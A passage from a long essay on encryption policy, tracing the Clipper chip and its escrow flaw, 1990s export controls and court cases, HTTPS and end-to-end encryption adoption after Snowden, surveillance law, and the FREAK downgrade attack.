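1. The two telephones agreed on a fresh session key, which Skipjack used to encrypt the call.
2. Each chip also had a permanent unit key of its own. The chip used this to encrypt a copy of the session key.
3. The chip put the encrypted session key (80 bits), its serial number (32 bits) and a checksum (16 bits) into a 128-bit block, the Law Enforcement Access Field, or LEAF. It then encrypted the whole block with a family key that all the chips shared.
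4. The chip sent the LEAF at the start of the call. The receiving chip refused to decrypt anything until it had accepted a LEAF.
5. Police with legal authority recorded the call and used the family key to read the serial number. They took this number to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Treasury, each of which held one share of the unit key.
6. The police combined the two shares bit by bit, writing 1 where they differed and 0 where they matched. This produced the unit key, which unlocked the session key, which unlocked the call.

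Splitting the unit key meant that neither agency could listen in by itself, but this satisfied few people. NIST asked for comments on the proposal and received 320, of which two were favourable. In a March 1994 poll, 80% of Americans opposed Clipper. Diffie objected that public-key encryption had removed the need to trust a third party with one's keys, and that escrow restored that need.

Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, asked how the chips made sure that users sent the LEAF. The NSA had given him a prototype card called Tessera, which contained a close relative of Clipper, and had agreed to let him publish his findings. He worked out that the receiving chip could test only the LEAF's checksum. It couldn't check whether the LEAF contained the right session key, because it didn't know the sender's unit key.

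A 16-bit checksum has 65,536 possible values, so about one random block in 65,536 will pass. A user who wanted to keep the police out could feed random blocks to a chip until it accepted one, then send that block in place of the real LEAF. Skipjack would still encrypt the call at full strength, but anyone who opened the LEAF would find nonsense instead of the session key. The *New York Times* put the discovery on its front page.

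AT&T replied that the result didn't apply to its telephones. According to an article in the archive of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a spokesman said that Clipper generated its LEAF in real time and gave the user no access to it, whereas Tessera let the user access it. NIST (1994) maintained that the design had met its basic objective of giving users very secure communications that the police could still tap lawfully. That defence has some merit, because the flaw didn't help outsiders to eavesdrop and added little to what criminals could already do. As Senator Patrick Leahy pointed out that year, a sophisticated criminal was unlikely to choose the one code whose keys the government held.

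Leahy's objection applied to any voluntary scheme, and the FBI had seen the problem early. EPIC's *Efforts to Ban Encryption in the 1990s* describes internal FBI documents that the privacy group obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. In them, the bureau concluded that Clipper-type encryption would have to be mandatory. Bills and drafts along these lines circulated in 1995 and 1996, but Congress passed none of them, so the United States never banned the domestic use of strong encryption.

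### Bargaining over key length

After Clipper, the government tried to persuade companies to build escrow into their own software, with private firms holding the keys. From 1996 officials called the idea "key recovery", reasoning that customers who lost their keys would want a spare. In October 1996 Vice President Al Gore offered to let companies export 56-bit encryption for two years if they committed to developing key recovery. They would have to show progress every six months to keep their licences. Eleven companies, including Apple, IBM and RSA, formed an alliance to work on it, which eventually had more than fifty members.

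Their commitment was doubtful. Jarvis and Martin note in *A Milestone in Encryption Control* that in September 1997 Jim Bidzos, chief executive of founding member RSA, publicly compared key recovery to handing the government the keys to everyone's personal and professional lives.

Congress had asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to study encryption policy, and the result weakened the government's case. Opponents of the controls had expected little from the study panel, because many of its sixteen members were former officials and thirteen received security clearances. But in 1996 the panel concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. It recommended that no law bar any form of encryption within the United States, that DES products be easy to export, and that the government progressively relax export controls but not abolish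 them. The panel also found that people could debate the subject sensibly without classified information, which undermined officials' frequent claim that they knew more than they could disclose.

In November 1996 President Clinton moved most civilian encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's export controls. The move helped exporters less than they might have hoped, because many of the licensing staff moved to Commerce too and the Justice Department gained a say in licensing decisions. Commerce normally exempted software that was already public or that foreign suppliers already sold, but it denied both exemptions to encryption.

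The main concessions raised the key length that companies could export without much difficulty:

| Date | Mass-market encryption that companies could readily export |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 40-bit keys, with approved ciphers |
| 1997 | 56-bit keys, if the company promised to develop key recovery |
| September 1998 | 56-bit keys, with no such promise |
| January 2000 | Keys of any length, after a single review |

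Each concession trailed behind demand. By September 1998 EFF's machine had already broken a 56-bit key, and customers had come to expect 128 bits.

### Publishing a cipher: PGP and the courts

Philip Zimmermann, a programmer, released the email encryption program Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) in 1991. He had hurried to finish it after Senator Joe Biden proposed a bill provision saying communications companies should ensure the government could obtain readable messages. PGP was free and used far longer keys than the export rules allowed. Zimmermann said he meant it for Americans, but copies quickly reached other countries. US Customs opened an investigation in 1993, and prosecutors dropped the case in 1996 without giving a reason.

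Diffie and Landau suggest one explanation. MIT Press had published PGP's source code, the text that programmers write, as a book in a typeface that made it easy to scan back into a working file. The government did not challenge the book, perhaps because it expected to lose. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, and books are among the clearest examples of speech.

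In 1994 Phil Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department whether he could export a cryptography textbook and a floppy disk containing the book's source code. The department allowed the book but classed the disk as a munition. Karn sued and lost in March 1996, when a judge in Washington, DC held that the department's decision was a political question.

Daniel Bernstein had more success in court. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he had noticed that the rules restricted ciphers but not one-way hash functions, which turn any input into a short output that nobody can practically reverse. He wrote a program, less than four printed pages long, that turned a hash function into a cipher. The State Department told him that he needed a licence to publish the program and, at first, even his academic paper. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*,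 he sued in February 1995, and Judge Marilyn Patel ruled in his favour three times between April 1996 and August 1997, first on whether source code is speech, then on the munitions rules, and finally on the Commerce rules that had replaced them.

In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed with her by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to exchange ideas, as economists use graphs. The government had argued that code differs from a recipe because it can operate a machine directly. The majority answered that expression doesn't lose the protection it would otherwise have because it also has a practical function. The dissenting judge thought that most people who receive encryption code want to use it, not study its ideas, so exporting it is more like supplying a tool than making a speech.

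The ruling was narrower than its reputation, because the majority objected to the way the licensing worked. Officials could refuse a licence on vague grounds of national security or foreign policy, and could avoid the 90-day deadline by referring an application to the President. Courts could not review their decisions. The majority also said that not all software is expressive, and offered no opinion on object code, the strings of 0s and 1s that computers run. A law with clear criteria, firm deadlines and judicial review might have survived.

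In September 1999 the court withdrew even this narrow ruling so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government loosened the rules before the rehearing, and the court sent the case back to Judge Patel, who ruled in 2003 that Bernstein no longer had standing to sue.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. He lost his challenge to the encryption rules in 1998, but the Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000) reversed that decision and held that the First Amendment protects source code. The judges said national security can outweigh this protection if the government shows that the harm is real and that its rules would reduce it. They did not decide whether the encryption rules passed that test, and sent the case back for the lower court to consider the amended regulations. As Junger observed in LinuxSecurity's *The Bernstein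 Cryptography Case Is Dismissed*, his case became the leading precedent because the Bernstein opinion no longer stood. No appeals court ruling striking down the encryption controls remained in force.

### The retreat of 1999 and 2000

For a time in 1998 the controls looked likely to survive. The 33 countries that coordinated their export policies through the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed that year to stop controlling mass-market ciphers with keys of up to 64 bits. American officials took this to mean that every member would control ciphers with longer keys. Then details emerged of Echelon, an interception network that the United States ran with Britain and other English-speaking allies. Many Europeans suspected that it was used for commercial spying, and their governments became less willing to follow American policy on encryption.

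Congress was also moving to loosen the controls. The SAFE bill, which would have removed most export restrictions, attracted 258 sponsors in the House of Representatives, a majority but fewer than the 290 votes needed to override a veto if every member voted. In 1999 the bill cleared all five committees that had to consider it. On 16 September, before the full House could vote, the White House announced that it would make similar changes itself. Diffie and Landau point out that this let the administration keep the power to write the rules. They add that Gore was running for president and needed support from Silicon Valley.

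The new rules took effect on 14 January 2000. A company could export a retail product with keys of any length after one government review, and could ship the product if the government had not responded within thirty days. Anyone could post open-source encryption code after notifying the government. But officials kept more control over sales to foreign governments and over equipment for national communications networks, the main target of American interception. When the European Union removed most controls among its members and close partners that June, the United States followed within weeks.

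### Why the controls collapsed

In early 2021, Jarvis and Martin interviewed eleven participants, including former officials, company executives, cryptographers and campaigners, about why the government gave up key escrow. They date this to late 1997 and conclude that the decisive factor was the technology industry's warning that it would lose foreign customers. Export controls lasted another two years, so their answer explains only part of the failure to restrict encryption, though many of the same people fought over both policies.

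Officials couldn't keep ciphers from experts, but they had largely accepted this already, so their interviews are hard to reconcile with the claim that the policy failed because nobody can ban mathematics. PGP, the favourite example for that claim, was too difficult for most people to use. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the White House's committee on encryption, remembered it as background noise. Stewart Baker, the NSA's chief lawyer from 1992 to 1994, said that the agency expected criminals and hobbyists to write their own ciphers and to make mistakes that it could exploit. He said it would happily have accepted this in return for a guarantee that no company making over $10 million a year would ever write its own.

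Foreign availability mattered more indirectly. In 1993 a trade association counted 143 foreign encryption products against 133 American ones, and in 1999 researchers at George Washington University found over 500 foreign companies making or distributing such products in nearly 70 countries. These counts made the industry's warning believable, because a customer who disliked weak American software could buy something else, though they don't show how many people used the products. The counts also gave the government a security reason to ease the restrictions. William Reinsch, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department, said that if foreigners were going to buy encryption anyway, it was better for them to buy American products than Israeli or Russian ones that officials knew nothing about.

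The size of the industry's losses is much less certain. One 1998 forecast ranged from $35 billion to $95 billion over five years, depending heavily on assumptions. Baker recalled that nobody examined the argument closely. Companies might have satisfied foreign buyers by keeping encryption keys in the buyers' own countries, for example by holding Turkish customers' keys in Turkey under the control of Turkish courts. But companies did not want to try this, and the NSA had no credibility on software markets.

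Civil-liberties groups produced petitions, testimony and much of the public hostility to Clipper. Baker doubted they could have won alone, but thought them formidable together with Silicon Valley. Their influence is hard to separate from the industry's, since Microsoft and others supported the campaigners. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, disagreed with the other interviewees and gave most of the credit to the courts and to public anger about privacy.

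The courts probably had little to do with the end of key escrow. McConnell said that the briefings his committee sent to the President never mentioned the lawsuits as relevant. Jarvis and Martin report that a judge granted Junger an injunction in late 1996, which would have been a serious defeat for the government. But EFF lists such a document as a draft that Junger hoped the court would issue, so they probably mistook the draft for an actual ruling. Correcting this error strengthens their conclusion that the courts had little influence. The courts may have had more influence on the export rules. The September 1999 announcement came four months after Bernstein won on appeal, and the new rules spared the government a possible defeat in the Supreme Court.

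Kehl and colleagues call Blaze's discovery the final blow to Clipper, but the government pursued other forms of escrow for three more years. Blaze thinks escrow would have failed even without the flaw, because a database of everyone's keys would have attracted thieves and because Clipper required a special chip for something that software could increasingly do for almost nothing. A 1997 report by leading cryptographers, including Blaze and Diffie, argued more broadly that large-scale key recovery would be insecure and expensive. One campaigner told Jarvis and Martin that after this report officials could no longer ask the public to trust their expertise.

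The government was also divided. To justify the controls in public, officials talked about terrorists, drug dealers and paedophiles. This pushed their proposals towards what the police wanted, which was access to particular suspects' communications under a court order. The intelligence agencies wanted to sift foreign communications in bulk, and Diffie and Landau think the agencies lost enthusiasm as the plans stopped meeting their needs. The armed forces wanted to save money by buying ordinary commercial software, but manufacturers had little reason to put strong encryption into products they couldn't export.

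Key escrow needed the cooperation of companies and foreign governments, and by late 1997 it had neither. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, had declined to endorse it that spring, and the European Commission rejected it in October. The export controls could be enforced without companies' voluntary cooperation, which may be why they lasted longer. They ended when compliance had become expensive for a booming industry with allies in Congress. Diffie and Landau give more weight to technology than Jarvis and Martin do, since open-source software had no single manufacturer to license and foreign programmers could easily add encryption to it. Open-source software would probably have made the controls ineffective eventually, but it was only beginning to matter when the government gave in.

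### How much delay the controls bought

The export controls may have achieved their purpose even though the government eventually retreated. The legal scholar Michael Froomkin wrote in 1996 that a major goal had been to keep strong mass-market encryption from becoming widely available abroad. The controls did rather well by that standard. Diffie and Landau, who opposed them, say that the policy succeeded for forty of its fifty years, and that encryption still protected only a tiny fraction of the world's communications at the start of the new century. Blaze adds that the export rules discouraged companies from including strong encryption while engineers were designing the foundations of the web. If the agencies mainly wanted time, they got eight years after the 40-bit deal, and the rules of January 2000 still preserved their access to some of their most valuable targets.

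It is unclear how much of that time the controls gave them. Diffie and Landau name two other obstacles to the spread of encryption. It is hard to fit into a communication system, and it brings little benefit until nearly everyone has it, so nobody wants to pay for it first. In 2013, thirteen years after the rules changed, companies still had a great deal to encrypt, which suggests that these obstacles were substantial.

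Measuring the delay would require a similar world without the controls, and none exists. Comparing countries doesn't help much, because people used American software both in Denmark, which had no controls, and in France, which had strict controls even on domestic use. Comparing banks with other customers doesn't isolate the effect of the rules either, because banks could get licences for stronger encryption more easily but also had more reason to want it.

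The order of events still rules out some explanations. The flaw Blaze found was not enough to end key escrow, which lasted another three years, and a court ruling in 1999 cannot explain a decision made in 1997. The case also shows that an export rule can limit what most people use while experts get whatever encryption they want, at least when a few large companies dominate the market and depend on foreign sales. It can't show whether the domestic ban the FBI wanted would have worked better, or how long the controls would have lasted if the internet boom had come ten years later.

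## Measuring the spread of encryption after Snowden

Thirteen years after the United States loosened its export controls on encryption, most web pages and emails still crossed the internet unencrypted, so anyone tapping a cable could read them. Even in 2014, Firefox users loaded fewer than 30% of their pages over HTTPS, according to *The State of https Adoption on the Web* by Kerschbaumer, Braun and colleagues. Loosening the controls had made strong encryption legal to export, but somebody still had to build it into the products that people used.

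### Why legal encryption went unused

In 1999 Alma Whitten and Doug Tygar tested how hard PGP was to use by asking twelve people to sign and encrypt an email with a version that had buttons and menus. Most had not succeeded after 90 minutes, and three had sent the secret message unencrypted by mistake. Users had to create a key pair, find each recipient's public key and understand which key did what. They also couldn't send encrypted email to anyone who didn't have PGP.

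Snowden thought encryption would spread only if it was automatic. Popular Science's *Edward Snowden On How To End Mass Surveillance* reports that he told a technology conference in 2014 that people won't use encryption if they have to go three menus deep to turn it on.

For website owners, the problems were the price of certificates and the work of installing them. Aas, Barnes and colleagues found in *Let's Encrypt* that the five largest certificate authorities charged an average of $178 in 2015 for a one-year certificate covering a single domain. Administrators often spent more than an hour on unfamiliar commands to install one, and had to repeat the work when it expired. A 2013 survey found that only 45% of certificates on HTTPS servers were correctly configured, and that about 13% were so badly configured that some visitors couldn't reach the site.

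Website owners also had little incentive to encrypt. They paid for the certificate, while most of the benefit went to visitors who rarely noticed it. Helme adds in *The encrypted web is coming* that many hosting companies sold HTTPS as a premium extra, and that advertising held other sites back. Browsers warn users when an encrypted page loads unencrypted material, so a newspaper that depended on advertisements couldn't easily switch until its advertising suppliers had.

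### How much of the web is encrypted

The best record of how encryption spread comes from anonymous statistics that browser makers collect from users. The table's Firefox figures come from Kerschbaumer and colleagues, Willison (2025) and Tech Newsday's *Let's Encrypt issues three billionth certificate*. Its Chrome figures come from Aas and colleagues and from *HTTPS by default*, by Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025) of Google's security team. The Chrome ranges reflect differences between operating systems.

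| Date | Browser | Page loads over HTTPS |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Firefox | under 30% |
| 2015 | Chrome | 30–45% |
| Start of 2016 | Firefox | 39% |
| 2019 | Chrome | 72–95% |
| About 2020 | Chrome | 95–99% |
| November 2022 | Firefox | 82% |
| January 2025 | Firefox, new method | 92% |
| December 2025 | Firefox, old method | about 80% |

Much of the apparent gap between the browsers exists because Mozilla, which makes Firefox, originally counted errors, redirects and stored pages in ways that understate the use of HTTPS. Using new measurements from over 140 million users in early 2025, Kerschbaumer and colleagues found that 2.4% of page loads still used unencrypted connections to public websites. Another 5.5% went to local addresses, such as the settings page of a home router. Certificate authorities can't vouch for these addresses, because millions of routers share the same one and nobody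 owns it.

Thompson and colleagues put Chrome's HTTPS share for public websites alone at nearly 97% on Linux, 98% on Windows and over 99% on Android and Mac in October 2025. TechnologyChecker's *HTTPS Usage Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) found that 98.6% of the requests people made through Cloudflare's network in the four weeks to mid-July 2026 used encryption. Cloudflare makes HTTPS easy for the sites it serves, so this figure may be a little high for the web as a whole.

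Small choices in how to count page loads can greatly change the measured share of encryption. In *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web*, Felt, Barnes and colleagues imagine two people who search on Google, which uses HTTPS, and then read the same nine unencrypted results. One opens each result in a new tab, so a tenth of that person's page loads are encrypted. The other uses the back button between results, reloading Google each time, so half are encrypted.

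Encryption was much less widespread in the early years when measured by websites instead of visits. In February 2017, Felt and colleagues found that 87% of the hundred most popular sites supported HTTPS, compared with 40% of the top million, and only 10% of the top million used it by default. Thompson, Savage and colleagues (2018) likewise found that most visits were encrypted because of a minority of popular sites. Protection also varies by region. In early 2025 the Firefox figure was 96.8% in North America and 80.5% in Africa. It was only 51.2% in Sudan and 55.2% in Myanmar, where civil wars give people good reason to fear surveillance.

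In Chrome's figures, the unencrypted share fell from 55–70% in 2015 to 1–5% by about 2020, halving every 10 to 16 months. This is roughly as fast as the slow defenders in the earlier arithmetic about adaptation buffers, who halved their exposure every 12 months. But encryption was unusually easy to deploy, because a few browser makers and large websites could change a huge number of connections at once.

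### Free certificates and firmer browsers

Let's Encrypt is a non-profit certificate authority that opened to the public in December 2015. It gives away certificates, and software does all the work of issuing them:

1. A program on the website's server creates a key pair for its account and registers the public key with Let's Encrypt.
2. The program asks for a certificate for a particular domain name.
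3. Let's Encrypt replies with a random string of characters.
4. The program puts this string in a file at an agreed address on the website.
5. Let's Encrypt fetches the file. If the string matches, whoever made the request must control the site.
6. The program sends the public key that the website will use, and Let's Encrypt signs a certificate for it.

Let's Encrypt's certificates lasted only 90 days, which pushed administrators to automate renewal. Automation also made it possible to issue certificates for free. Let's Encrypt spent about $3 million in 2018 and had issued 538 million certificates by January 2019. Free certificates made automation more useful, because a hosting company could turn on HTTPS for all its customers without arranging millions of small payments. Around 200 hosting companies had done so by 2019. W3Techs' *Usage statistics and market share of Let's Encrypt as SSL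 certificate authority* shows that about 60% of all websites now use Let's Encrypt.

Earlier attempts at free authentication had failed because browsers and websites both had to change. One such standard appeared in 2012, but websites had no reason to adopt it because no major browser supported it, and browser makers had no reason to support it because no websites used it. Let's Encrypt avoided this problem by persuading an established authority, IdenTrust, to vouch for its certificates, so they worked in existing browsers from the first day.

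Browser makers meanwhile made unencrypted sites less attractive. They limited some new features to HTTPS pages, and in early 2017 Chrome and Firefox began warning people who were about to type a password or card number into an unencrypted page. According to Decipher's *Google Chrome to Enable HTTPS Default Browsing* (2025), Chrome labelled all HTTP sites "Not Secure" in 2018 and began trying HTTPS first for typed addresses in 2021. Google's search engine also ranked encrypted sites higher, though Google called this a very lightweight signal.

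Optional protection achieved much less. Firefox has a setting that refuses unencrypted connections unless the user agrees to each one. Only about two million people ever turned it on, and about a third of them turned it off again. Attack & Defense's *HTTPS First in Firefox 136* (2025) describes how Mozilla responded by introducing a gentler version, which tries HTTPS first and silently falls back to an unencrypted connection if that fails. Google tested a stricter default on a small share of Chrome users and found that the median user saw less than one warning a week. It then announced that Chrome would ask permission before a user first opens any unencrypted public site, starting with the version due in October 2026.

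### Treating surveillance as an attack

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a largely volunteer body, writes many of the technical standards the internet runs on. Farrell (2023), in *Ten Years After*, recalls that its members had known the kind of surveillance Snowden revealed was possible, but that its scale alarmed and annoyed them. In May 2014, after a debate of more than a thousand emails, the IETF adopted a short statement that pervasive monitoring is a technical attack, which designers should mitigate where possible.

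The word "attack" refers to the technique, whatever the motive. A tap on a cable works equally well for a police force, a foreign spy or a thief, so a protocol that defeats the tap stops all three. The statement was not binding, but working groups could now cite it to justify the extra work that privacy required.

Several standards followed. A new version of TLS, the protocol that encrypts HTTPS connections, hid more of the opening exchange between browser and website. Other standards encrypted the lookups that turn a site's name into a numerical address, which had revealed which sites people visited even when the pages were encrypted. Email changed even more. In 2013 most messages passed between mail servers unencrypted, but ten years later more than 90% were encrypted in transit.

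### Messages that the service cannot read

The free messaging app Signal removed most of the obstacles that had defeated PGP's users. It creates keys automatically and stores a supply of public keys on Signal's server, so a sender can start an encrypted conversation with someone whose phone is off. It changes the encryption key with every message and deletes the old ones, so a thief who steals today's key can't use it to decrypt last month's messages.

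WhatsApp began building this method, the Signal Protocol, into its app in 2014. It finished in April 2016, when it had about a billion users, none of whom had to learn anything about keys. Google later used the protocol in its Messages app. Facebook Messenger offered it as an option from 2016 but made it the default only in December 2023.

That delay had consequences. Whittaker (2024), in *AI, Encryption, and the Sins of the 90s*, describes a Nebraska mother who went to prison after helping her daughter to have an abortion. Facebook's owner, Meta, had given the police their unencrypted Messenger conversations, which became key evidence. (Meredith Whittaker is president of Signal, so she has an interest in the argument as well as expertise.)

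End-to-end encryption is still spreading, though governments have reversed it in places. In May 2026, Apple and Google extended it to messages between iPhones and Android phones that use RCS, the successor to ordinary text messages (Klosowski, 2026, *Victory! End-to-End Encrypted RCS Comes to Apple and Android Chats*). In February 2025, Apple stopped offering new users in Britain optional end-to-end encryption of cloud backups, after reports that the government had secretly ordered it to provide access. Messaging has no equivalent of the browser statistics, so we know which services offer end-to-end encryption but not what share of the world's messages it covers.

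### How much was due to Snowden

HTTPS use was already growing before Snowden's disclosures. Felt and colleagues cite scans from 2012 and 2013 in which the number of top-million sites with certificates rose by 23%. The two teams that created Let's Encrypt joined forces in May 2013, a month before the first newspaper story. Google began encrypting Gmail connections by default in January 2010, although Popular Science attributes that decision to the disclosures.

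The timing of the later growth also suggests other causes. The Firefox figure doubled between 2016 and 2019, several years after the disclosures but just as certificates became free and browser warnings became more prominent. In February 2017 the typical Firefox user in Japan loaded 37% of pages over HTTPS, and in South Korea 33%, compared with 67% in the United States. By early 2025 the shares were 93.8% in Japan, 91.2% in South Korea and 96.4% in the United States. Mozilla calculated the two sets of figures differently, but that can't explain so large a change. People in Japan and South Korea heard the same news in 2013 as everyone else, so something later must have closed most of the gap.

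Free certificates explain only part of the spread of HTTPS. In September 2019, Let's Encrypt had issued more of the certificates in use than all its competitors combined, but its certificates secured only 3.7% of new HTTPS connections in the test version of Firefox. Most browsing goes to a few large sites, which could always afford a certificate. Felt and colleagues attribute those sites' switch to HTTPS to public demand and to the features that browsers reserved for it. Willison thinks it is hard to overestimate Let's Encrypt's effect on web security, and that may be right for small sites. Its indirect effect may have been larger, since browser makers could more fairly shame unencrypted sites once certificates were free.

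Companies also had commercial reasons to encrypt. Some internet providers inserted their own advertisements into unencrypted pages or built profiles of customers from the pages those customers read. Google found that HTTPS improved YouTube for most viewers because it stopped network equipment from corrupting the video.

Snowden's influence is clearest where engineers and companies responded to a specific disclosure. Google strengthened the protection of traffic between its data centres after learning that the NSA was spying on its infrastructure, and the IETF wrote its statement about surveillance in direct response to the disclosures. Whittaker adds that technology companies needed to regain their customers' trust. The disclosures probably brought forward a good deal of work and made privacy easier to argue for, while cheaper certificates and pressure from browsers spread HTTPS to most of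 the web. Nobody can measure how much each contributed, because the disclosures reached every country at once and left no comparison group.

### What the law changed in the same years

Congress acted faster than those adopting encryption to limit the surveillance of phone records. The USA FREEDOM Act of June 2015 ended the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' records, which listed who had called whom, when and for how long. From that November, the phone companies kept the records, and the NSA needed a court's approval to search for particular numbers. The NSA abandoned this narrower programme in 2019, and the legal authority for it lapsed in 2020.

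Encryption could not easily have done the same, because a phone company has to know which number to connect. The law was therefore most effective in an area where encryption was weak. It also ended a programme of doubtful value, since a federal privacy board had reported in 2014 that it could find no case in which the phone records had made a concrete difference against a threat to the United States.

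A more useful programme, authorised by Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, survived. It lets the government obtain foreigners' communications from American companies without an individual warrant, and it inevitably gathers some messages to and from Americans. Congress renewed it in January 2018 for six years and, after a short extension, in April 2024 for two more. A 2024 amendment to require a warrant for searching the collected data for Americans' communications failed on a tied vote in the House of Representatives. The 2024 law also widened the range of companies the government could compel to help.

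The Nation's *The Key to Ending Mass Surveillance?* claimed that no law had been proved to permanently remove a productive and cost-effective foreign surveillance capability on human-rights or constitutional grounds. The history of Section 702 fits that claim, and the end of the phone records programme doesn't contradict it. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier, who helped journalists interpret Snowden's documents, goes further in the collection to which Farrell contributed. He writes that the NSA's legal powers had not been restricted at all, but that is too strong given the 2015 Act.

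Another advantage of encryption over law is that it works against any eavesdropper. An American statute can't restrain Russian or Chinese intelligence agencies, or criminals. The browser statistics measure how widely encryption spread, but it is much harder to say how far it reduced surveillance, because the NSA publishes no comparable figure for what it can still read. Schneier doubts that the agency became any less aggressive. Whittaker sees governments' renewed efforts to weaken end-to-end encryption as a sign that they lost access they valued, which is plausible, but the evidence is indirect.

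### What encryption left exposed

Metadata, the record of who communicated with whom and when, can reveal as much as the messages themselves. The Nation gives the example of two colleagues who exchange a burst of texts, followed by calls to an abortion clinic and, six weeks later, a payment between them. An observer could guess what happened without reading the texts. Someone watching an HTTPS connection can likewise often see the website's name and the amount of data transferred. The Tor network hides more by passing traffic through several volunteers' computers, so that no single computer has both its origin and its destination, but few people use Tor for ordinary browsing.

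End-to-end encryption gives no protection once a phone is hacked, because the messages are readable on its screen. Encryption was partly intended to push spies toward hacking. The Nation argues that spies who can no longer copy everything from a cable have to break into devices one at a time, and that the expense and the risk of discovery limit them to important targets. That argument would be weaker if hacking became cheaper.

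AI assistants create another way into the device. *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* (Portnoy and Klosowski, 2026) points out that secure messengers assume the content at each end stays private to the people in the conversation. An assistant that reads the screen and sends the text to a company's servers violates this assumption, even though the encryption remains intact. In November 2026, Signal changed its phone apps to make it harder for AI agents to read private chats and turned the protection on by default (Klosowski, 2026, *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents*).

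Encryption did least to protect the data that companies collect, because HTTPS protects data only until it reaches their servers. Several companies in the NSA's PRISM programme handed over stored data under legal orders, and encrypting the connection to them did not protect that data. Farrell thinks internet engineers responded well to government surveillance but let commercial surveillance grow enormously, perhaps because so many of them work for the companies responsible.

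### Did the victory of the 1990s help corporate surveillance?

Whittaker traces this failure to the earlier fight over export controls. In 1997 the Clinton administration published an electronic commerce framework that endorsed advertising as a source of revenue and put no limits on private surveillance. Two years later it ended the export controls on strong encryption. Companies quickly used encryption to protect card payments, but large email providers left PGP out of their standard services because reading users' data was profitable. Government agencies could then quietly ask those companies for the data. In Whittaker's view, the campaigners of the 1990s had traded privacy for encryption. She calls the end of the controls a win in a narrow sense, but says online commerce and corporate databases could not have grown so vastly without strong encryption.

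Daniel Bernstein, whose lawsuit had challenged the controls, disputes that last claim on his cr.yp.to blog. Amazon's revenue grew from about $16 million in 1996 to $1.64 billion in 1999, while export rules still limited 95% of encrypted web connections to weak 512-bit RSA keys. Facebook reached half a billion users by 2010, when its connections were reportedly unencrypted. Credit agencies and marketing firms had been compiling computerised files on people since the 1960s. Bernstein asks how continued export controls would have stopped any of this, and finds no answer in Whittaker's talk.

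He is right about the mechanism. Weak encryption might eventually have led to enough theft to frighten customers away, but online commerce has survived many other kinds of attack, and nothing suggests that this one would have been decisive. Bernstein also shows that campaigners didn't see the state as the only threat. A well-known 1993 manifesto warned that people could not expect corporations to grant them privacy either.

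Whittaker's broader point holds despite the rebuttal. When encryption was legal, companies still decided whose data to protect and from whom, and they seldom protected it from themselves. Keeping the export controls wouldn't have changed that, but a privacy law might have.

### The case against the six conditions

Mass surveillance meets the first condition for replacing a prohibition fairly well. Legal limits ended one American programme, but they left Section 702 in place and could not bind foreign agencies.

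The second condition, that a few actors can deploy the defence by default, explains most of the success. Browser makers, hosting companies and WhatsApp protected billions of people who never made a decision about it. The same few actors can also repair the defence. After news of weaknesses in some encryption algorithms broke in December 2026, *What This Week's Cryptography News Means for You* (Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy, 2026) advised ordinary users simply to keep their software up to date, because the urgent work falls to industry.

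HTTPS blocks nearly all bulk reading of web pages from a cable, so it meets the third condition for that kind of attack, though not for metadata collection or hacked devices. Funding was harder to arrange. Large companies had a reason to pay for encryption because they wanted to win back customers, but small websites needed a charity funded mostly by technology firms. Hardly anyone with enough money wanted to pay for protection against advertising.

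The fifth condition, that the law permits the defence, holds for now but may not last. In early December 2026, Congress was preparing to vote on a defence bill that might include the STOP CSAM Act, a measure against child sexual abuse material. Mullin (2026) warns in *Congress Could Put Encrypted Messaging at Risk in Next Week's Defense Vote* that the act threatens anyone who uses encrypted messaging.

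Society can usually survive individual failures of encryption, so it could adopt encryption over seven years and tolerate the gaps. A dissident may die if the secret police read their messages, but the interception doesn't spread to everyone else, as an infection can.

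## What weak encryption and strong encryption each cost

Governments that want police to be able to read encrypted data argue that strong encryption protects criminals, while their opponents argue that weakened encryption exposes everyone to criminals and foreign spies. Both sides can point to real harm, but their evidence is hard to compare. Internet scans count the servers that an attacker could have exploited and police statistics count the messages that officers could not read, but neither measures how many people were harmed.

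### How 1990s keys weakened the web in 2015

The designers of the web's encryption protocol included weak options, such as 512-bit RSA keys, to comply with the American export rules of the 1990s. Nobody had to remove these "export-grade" options when the rules loosened in 2000, and many administrators kept them so that old software could still connect.

In March 2015 researchers disclosed FREAK, short for Factoring RSA Export Keys, an attack that pushed modern browsers into using the old keys:

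1. The attacker gets between the browser and the website, for example by controlling a Wi-Fi network, and alters the browser's opening message so that it requests export-grade RSA.
2. A server that still supports this option replies with a temporary 512-bit public key, signed with its real key.
3. The browser should reject the short key, since it never asked for one. Because of a bug, several popular browsers accepted it.
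4. The browser uses the short key to encrypt the secret from which both sides derive their session keys. An attacker who has already factored the short key can recover this secret, then read or change the traffic.

*A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* (Adrian, 2016) reports that factoring an export-grade key cost about $100. Many servers used the same temporary key for long periods, so an attacker could factor it in advance.

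Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet daily and found that 36.7% of HTTPS servers with browser-trusted certificates accepted export keys on the day of the disclosure, but only 6.5% did a week later. The share probably fell so fast because a few large operators each reconfigured many servers. Among the million most popular sites, where more owners had to reconfigure their own servers, the share fell only from 9.6% to 8.5% that week.

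An Australian state election began less than two weeks after the disclosure of FREAK. *The New South Wales iVote System* (2015) reports that the online voting site relied on a separate server vulnerable to FREAK, so an attacker on a voter's network could have compromised the voting system.

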